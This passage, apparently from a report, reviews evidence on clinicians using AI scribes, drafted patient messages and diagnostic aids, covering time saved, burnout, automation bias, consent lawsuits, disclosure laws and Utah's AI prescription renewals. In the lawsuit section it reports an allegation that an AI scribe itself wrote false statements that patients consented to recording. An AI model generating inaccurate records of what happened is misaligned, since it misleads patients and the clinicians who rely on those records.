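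The Dutch and Toronto studies give some of the reasons. Dutch GPs whose scribe was not connected to the health record sometimes forgot to start it, particularly in urgent or complex cases. Almost all of them had to type up the physical examination themselves, because they had not described their findings aloud. One kept making his own notes because he could not rely on the scribe's. All 17 Toronto doctors described having to correct errors, which they often had to remember until after the visit.

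Five of the Toronto doctors also remembered their patients less well. One of them could normally reread last month's note and know within 15 seconds what the visit had been about, but this did not work with notes she had not written. She had also used her half-finished notes to spot questions she had forgotten to ask. A doctor who remembers less of a visit is probably less able to notice what a draft has left out.

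### Time saved

In the UCLA trial, the researchers assigned 238 doctors at random to Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. Doctors with Nabla's scribe had been taking 4 minutes 30 seconds to write a note, and this fell by 41 seconds. But the doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla's scribe saved about 23 seconds a note. Microsoft's scribe had no detectable effect on time.

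These averages include notes that doctors wrote without the scribe. If the whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits at which doctors used Nabla's scribe, it was about 78 seconds for each of those visits. This estimate is rough because doctors may have chosen the visits where the scribe would help most.

Studies without random assignment have found reductions in documentation time of a similar size. Van Linschoten and colleagues had an observer time every task, and documentation took 42.7 seconds less per visit with the scribe, but visits did not become significantly shorter. At the five American hospitals, researchers compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. The users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half a patient more per week, but the time they spent in the record outside working hours did not differ significantly.

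Kaiser Permanente reports that its Northern California doctors used an AI scribe more than 2.5 million times in a year and saved nearly 16,000 hours. That is about 23 seconds per use. At that rate, a doctor would need more than 150 visits a day to save the hour a day cited in the title of the American Medical Association's article on the same medical group. Some heavy users may have saved that much, but the average doctor did not.

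Ohio State's pilot is one of the most favourable reports. From mid-January to mid-March 2024, 24 physicians and other clinicians tried Microsoft's scribe in primary care, cardiology, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2024) says that 80% of them completed the pilot and that the scribe saved up to four minutes per visit. Four minutes was the maximum saving, not the typical one, and the pilot had no comparison group. The completion rate is better evidence that clinicians tolerated the scribe than that they preferred it, although the hospital let them keep it afterwards and a few went back to their old routine.

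The saving appears smaller in the hospital's own later figures. In July 2024 it offered the scribe to all its outpatient clinicians, and 100 of them saved a total of 64 hours in the first two weeks, which is 38 minutes each, or about four minutes per working day. New users may have tried it at only a few visits, so the saving could have grown with practice.

Clinicians' estimates of the time AI saves can also exceed what the software records. In a Hawaii pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the health record's logs showed 13.6 minutes saved per day, a little over an hour in a five-day week, while clinicians reported saving hours a week. Perhaps they counted reduced effort as saved time.

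### Burnout

In the UCLA trial, scores for burnout (exhaustion and detachment caused by work) improved by about 7% with either scribe compared with usual practice. Microsoft's scribe had this effect even though it saved no detectable time. Burnout was a secondary outcome, and Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm the result. The doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have affected their questionnaire answers more than it affected the logs.

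The Wisconsin trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to get an AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Burnout fell by 20%, and the improvement lasted for all 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Professional fulfilment did not improve significantly. The design is fair to clinicians because they all eventually get the scribe, but other changes over the 24 weeks could be confused with the scribe's effect.

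Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 Duke clinicians try two scribes in random order. Burnout fell with both, and clinicians were more satisfied with one, which also saved about three more minutes a day than the other. Every clinician had a scribe in both periods, so the study had no randomized comparison with working without one. The fall in burnout was measured by comparing volunteers before and after they started using a scribe.

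*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025), also a before-and-after comparison, found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, among 263 clinicians at six health systems. Clinicians who volunteer for a pilot when they are most exhausted would probably feel somewhat better a month later even without the scribe. In Hawaii, burnout did not change significantly.

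Clinicians seem to get more relief than the time saved would explain. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the study at five hospitals, thinks the time saved probably doesn't fully explain the fall in burnout seen elsewhere. The Toronto doctors offer a plausible reason. They no longer had to listen, type and think at once, and one called having a single task at a time "such a relief". If that is the main benefit, counting minutes understates the value of scribes, and clinicians would have a reason to dislike careful checking, which brings back some of the mental work.

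### Draft replies

Clinicians have been slower to use AI drafts of messages to patients. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 21 studies, includes one by Garcia and colleagues (2024) in which 162 clinicians at an American hospital received draft replies from GPT-4 for five weeks. The clinicians used 20% of the drafts, but their average task load still fell from 61.3 to 47.3, as did their exhaustion.

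It is odd that drafts clinicians mostly ignored would lighten their work that much. A poor draft may still help someone start writing, or the tool may have helped a minority of clinicians a great deal. The study had no comparison group, its clinicians were early adopters, and 30% did not answer the follow-up survey. Those who found the drafts useless may have been the least likely to answer.

The 20% figure also doesn't measure how much clinicians edited. A clinician who sends a draft after changing one word and one who keeps only the greeting both count as having used it. Researchers at UC San Diego reported in 2024 that once drafts were available, clinicians spent about a fifth longer reading messages, took no less time to reply, and sent replies about 18% longer. The drafts didn't save time, but these results suggest that clinicians read them, at least early on.

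Patients can seldom tell that a reply began as an AI draft. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that UC San Diego Health began labelling AI-assisted messages in 2025, but that no widely adopted professional norm covers when or how clinicians should tell patients about AI use. Most American adults told Pew Research Center that they want to know, but hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to tell them.

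### Alerts and diagnostic suggestions

Clinicians can ignore an alert without telling anyone, so their behaviour is easiest to study when the software asks them to respond. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, a machine-learning program called TREWS warned clinicians of possible sepsis and asked them to evaluate each alert. Researchers reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts.

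Clinicians who rejected warnings were not necessarily wrong. A program that catches sepsis early has to warn about many patients who turn out not to have it, and the clinicians supervising it are supposed to dismiss those warnings. An acceptance rate can't show whether clinicians rejected the right warnings without a record of what happened to each patient.

Doctors responded less favorably to older warnings. A 2006 review of drug-safety alerts, which use fixed rules instead of machine learning, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many warned of interactions that doctors already knew about or that did not matter for the patient, and such warnings probably contribute to alert fatigue.

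Added workload is another reason staff might give up on a tool, according to the workload review. When 40 clinicians and nurses in a paediatric emergency department used an AI sepsis alert, their workload score rose from 43 to 57, although they rated their trust in the alert at 3.8 out of 5. Improving trust alone may therefore not keep a tool in use.

Radiologists had a similar experience with software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. In a German study of 91 cases, their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes per case, probably because they had to check the software's marks as well as the scan, though they did not report a significantly higher workload. By contrast, two decision aids for treating children and giving large blood transfusions lowered clinicians' workload, but in simulations where no other patients were waiting. Still, it makes sense that clinicians would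 prefer guidance on a decision they are already making to an interruption about a different one.

### Opting out in England

Few clinics make it easy for patients to refuse AI chart summaries or risk scores. Withdrawing consent to share their records is one of the few ways patients can act on a concern about data without confronting their doctor.

In May 2021, the body that then ran the NHS's data systems in England announced that it would copy patients' GP records, with codes in place of names, into a central database for planning and research. Records would be included unless patients opted out. Campaigners and newspapers warned that private companies could gain access to the data, and more than a million people registered a national opt-out in June. The government delayed the collection, then postponed it indefinitely in July.

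England had about 60 million registered patients, so around 2% opted out that month. This is far below the shares who tell pollsters they worry about privacy, but it is a lot of people for an action that took some effort and depended on hearing about the plan. The other 98% were not necessarily content, because patients stayed in by default.

The plan was not specifically about AI, so the opt-outs measure distrust of data leaving the GP's surgery. Surveys also find that patients are much warier of companies and governments than of the people treating them. Opt-outs surged when people learned more about the plan, which supports the New York finding on scribes. But some of the news coverage may have been alarming rather than informative, so the surge doesn't show how many people would have opted out after a neutral explanation.

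### The lawsuits over recordings

In late November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over a visit that July. He claims that the clinic recorded him with the Abridge AI scribe without his consent and that he found out by reading his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. The patient is seeking to represent others as well in a class action.

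The patient also claims that the record says he consented. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports an allegation that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists a second Californian case, Stewart v. Kurien, alongside this one and says the claim is that the scribe itself generated the false statements. If that proves true, a hospital that counts refusals from its notes would count patients who were never asked as having agreed.

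On 8 April 2026, patients filed a similar proposed class action in federal court against two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. They too had used Abridge. Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission, as eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* points out, so the dispute is about whether clinicians asked. The Sharp case was still open in April, and Holland & Knight still listed it and the Stewart case in May. The latest reports of all these suits date from that spring and describe allegations, not findings.

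The patients are suing under California's Invasion of Privacy Act and its law on the confidentiality of medical information. They rely on these older laws because, according to Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*, the state's newer AI laws deal mainly with disclosure and deception, not with recording in the examination room.

### Rules on telling patients

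California's Assembly Bill 3030 has been in force since 1 January 2025. When a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

The law also exempts any message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. Most draft replies fall under this exemption, since a clinician must open the draft to send it. Californian patients therefore have a legal right to know about an AI message that nobody checked, but not about one that a clinician skimmed. UC San Diego goes further than the law requires by labelling AI-assisted messages. The exemption gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician involved, which most patients want, but it doesn't depend on how careful the review is.

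Rules on AI scribes differ mainly in whether clinics only have to make the information available to patients or must get their consent. *Regulating the drafting fiction* reports that Australian guidance lets clinics tell patients through waiting-room posters, registration forms or booking information. Saskatchewan, in Canada, expects clinics to obtain and document express written consent before using a scribe. A poster takes none of the doctor's time, but patients who never look at it are counted as not having refused. Asking for a signature takes longer but at least makes each patient decide, although someone can sign a form without reading it.

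## Tests of whether human review catches AI errors

Patients who want a clinician to check AI output expect the check to stop mistakes. Researchers test this by planting errors in the output and counting how many of them clinicians catch. Clinics can't easily measure how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary practice, because nobody records the ones they miss.

### Draft replies and visit notes

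In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patient messages. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

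In one test, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient portal messages containing four errors. Each error got past at least 65% of them, and only one doctor caught all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

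Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least another fifth must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful.

The doctors knew that no real patient was at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and doctors may look for errors less if they are much rarer in practice. The study also had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so it doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made without AI.

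Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements because nothing on the page looks odd. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of software that checks AI-written notes, cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed notes without the source document and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. Doctors who sign an AI scribe's notes have the advantage of having been at the visit, but some of the Toronto doctors remembered their visits less well once they used a scribe.

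Human review can work well on other errors. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of those errors were probably misheard words, which a reader can spot. The catch rate for current AI scribes is unknown. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that published scribe studies measure time and burnout but not whether clinicians catch the errors.

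### Doctors given wrong advice

Consulting AI about a diagnosis differs from checking a draft because the advice can change what the doctor thinks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

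Specialists scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a 14-point gap after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether AI that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

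Radiologists have done worse in a similar test. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 test cases had a wrong one, far more than a system in clinical use would produce. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

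AI can also mislead reviewers when it fails to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's NHS examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts, Sánchez reports. For the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Readers who rely on the software to mark suspicious areas may look less closely at unmarked areas.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI isn't always showing automation bias, since a hard case can mislead both the doctor and the software. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some, which the researchers chose at random.

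When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 55.8%, though it could be due to chance. Overall the assistant helped, as the doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, but consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors without AI could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

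Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. Researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the AI's assessments. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would also have written ordinary notes, so the result doesn't show that doctors checked the assessments.

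### Training, explanations and warnings

Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The AI's errors still did harm. The course may have reduced that harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with planted errors in three. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and shown a traffic light with a score for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

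The improvement is real, but its size is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models. Those models may spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that language models make on their own, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Showing doctors an AI's sources can both help and harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers.

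| Situation | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who thought a citation backed a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. The numbers in the second row are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Doctors already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to think the citation supported it, although they were told to judge the two separately. Requiring AI to cite sources therefore protects patients only if doctors read the sources closely enough to notice when they don't support the answer.

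Written explanations have a similar weakness. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations that contained errors made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. Most of the Emory clinicians expected explanations to raise clinicians' trust, but that might happen whether or not the output is right.

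### Doctor, AI, or both

In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues report that doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when the doctors saw the AI's answers. Readers can use the published counts to calculate the AI's accuracy alone on the same 736 decisions and compare it with the doctors'.

| Who answers | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctor after seeing the AI's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
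| AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Right whenever either the doctor or the AI was right | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Their final answers corrected 31 of its 92 mistakes, about a third, which is also the share of faulty drafts that the primary care doctors caught. But they also got 67 questions wrong that the AI had answered correctly. The last row shows that a perfect reviewer could have improved on the AI's answers, but the doctors couldn't reliably tell which answer to trust.

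Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a wider gap. They randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial by the same group on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer, and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone.

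Written cases favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4, which probably makes it harder for a doctor to add anything on such cases.

The best evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the extra detection did not come with more missed cancers.

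These trials show that clinicians with AI can beat clinicians alone. *AI Consilium* cites 2026 meta-analyses that find clinicians also diagnose better on average with language models than without them, though results vary widely and the studies have a substantial risk of bias. MASAI could not apply the stricter test of whether clinicians with AI also beat AI alone, because no group had their scans read only by AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only when the two readers fail on different cases. It cites experiments with online workers in which human-AI teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone only under specific conditions.

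Sánchez suggests one reason AI helps more with images. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, review should work better for a risk score or a medicine list that a clinician can compare with the chart than for a fluent summary of a long illness. Nobody has tested this directly.

### Do clinicians lose their skills?

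Most physicians told the AMA that they worry about AI eroding skills. The only direct evidence Sánchez found of such erosion is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the 19 doctors, all experienced, did without AI. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

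The 6-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have changed between them. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline.

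*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
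|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of vigilance might be temporary, but it could last as long as a hospital keeps using AI.

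The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Neither study covers the AI features that are spreading fastest in health records. Raka and colleagues worry most about trainees, who learn to reason partly by writing notes and may never acquire that skill if they only edit AI drafts. They propose regular exercises with the AI off and practice on notes with planted errors. That practice would also measure how many errors trainees catch.

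### A thousand drafts

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 5% of them, or 50, contain an error that matters. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors would still send 20 of those replies, and reviewers who catch 90% would send 5. Reviewers in the 2025 simulation caught about one in three errors, and at that rate they would send about 33.

Careful review takes time. The table assumes, for illustration, that catching 60% takes one minute per draft and catching 90% takes three.

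| | Catch 60% | Catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 30 | 45 |
| Errors sent to patients | 20 | 5 |
| Review time | 17 hours | 50 hours |
| Review time per error stopped | 33 minutes | 67 minutes |

The extra care stops 15 more errors and takes 33 more hours, or more than two hours per error. That time is well spent if the error is a missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis, but not if it is a harmless slip. A clinic might spend three minutes on each message that mentions symptoms and less on requests for paperwork, if it can sort them correctly.

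AI-drafted replies to patients save clinicians little time that they could spend on checking. NYU researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, so another 20 seconds of checking per draft would cancel it. Notes take longer to edit, with clinicians averaging 4.5 minutes per draft in a simulation cited in *For the record*.

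When AI makes fewer errors, reviewers spend more time for each one they catch. If only 1% of drafts contained an error, the one-minute reviewers would catch 6 errors in the same 17 hours, or one every three hours or so. They might also catch a smaller share of the errors, since people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

The example assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into good drafts. If reviewers who caught 60% of the errors also introduced a mistake into 3.2% of the 950 good drafts, they would add about as many errors as they removed. The dermatologists gave wrong final answers to about 10% of the questions that the AI had answered correctly. That rate probably overstates how often a reviewer would add an error to a draft, because the dermatologists had first answered each question themselves. It still shows that review can add errors as well as remove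 them.

### Laws that require review

Since 1 September 2025, Texas has allowed clinicians to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record only if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI, according to the Texas Legislature. The requirement is part of Senate Bill 1188, a law on electronic health records, and the review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Clinicians must also tell patients about the AI, according to Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*.

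The law makes a clinician responsible for the record, as many patients want, but its text sets no minimum review time or share of errors that must be caught. A doctor who opens a record and signs it ten seconds later could claim to have reviewed it. The duty also appears in a section on diagnosis, so it is less clear whether it covers an AI scribe that only writes notes.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override them and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

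None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include many medical devices. Many scribes and drafting tools will probably fall outside both groups.

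Awareness may not be enough, since the Pakistani doctors had been trained to evaluate AI critically and still followed bad advice. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that official guidance on medical AI rarely explains how to tell whether human oversight is working. Hospitals could test their oversight by putting known errors into the drafts that clinicians review, as long as software blocks those drafts from reaching patients.

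### AI that acts without a clinician

If reviewers catch few errors, health systems could improve the review or drop it where the AI is good enough. AI already screens people with diabetes for eye disease without human review. In a trial of 900 people that Sánchez describes, an autonomous system detected 87.2% of those with diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, meeting targets set in advance with the FDA.

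Utah is testing the same idea for prescriptions. On 6 January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The programme covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

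Medical Economics (2026) describes a chatbot that asks patients about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether they take the drug as prescribed. If it finds no warning signs, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. If it is unsure, it passes the case to a clinician. Doctors review its first 250 decisions in each class of drug before it renews drugs in that class on its own.

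Supporters argue that prescription renewals are routine, take up a lot of clinicians' time, and often come late because patients can't get or afford an appointment. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets is also at risk, so it is fair to compare AI renewals with the delays and mistakes of ordinary care. Doctronic also cites its own 2025 study of urgent-care video visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99% of cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in only four out of five cases.

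The pilot was not yet autonomous when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered results that the state published in May. It was still in its first phase, in which doctors check the AI's decisions. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

If the AI had been acting alone, about 9 in 100 of its renewals would have gone out against a doctor's judgement. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, and the doctors may sometimes have been wrong. But the 91% agreement rate could also overstate the AI's accuracy, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and may have been prone to automation bias. Utah has begun an independent review. Having doctors decide each case before they see the AI's answer would give a cleaner comparison.

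Clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah said that the pilot of AI prescription renewals had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The state has also considered whether to require the AI to check a patient's existing health record before renewing a drug. A memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) weighs the benefits of access to the record against how much information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. Without the record, the AI depends on what patients remember and choose to tell it, and a patient may not know that a recent blood test shows the drug is now unsafe for them.
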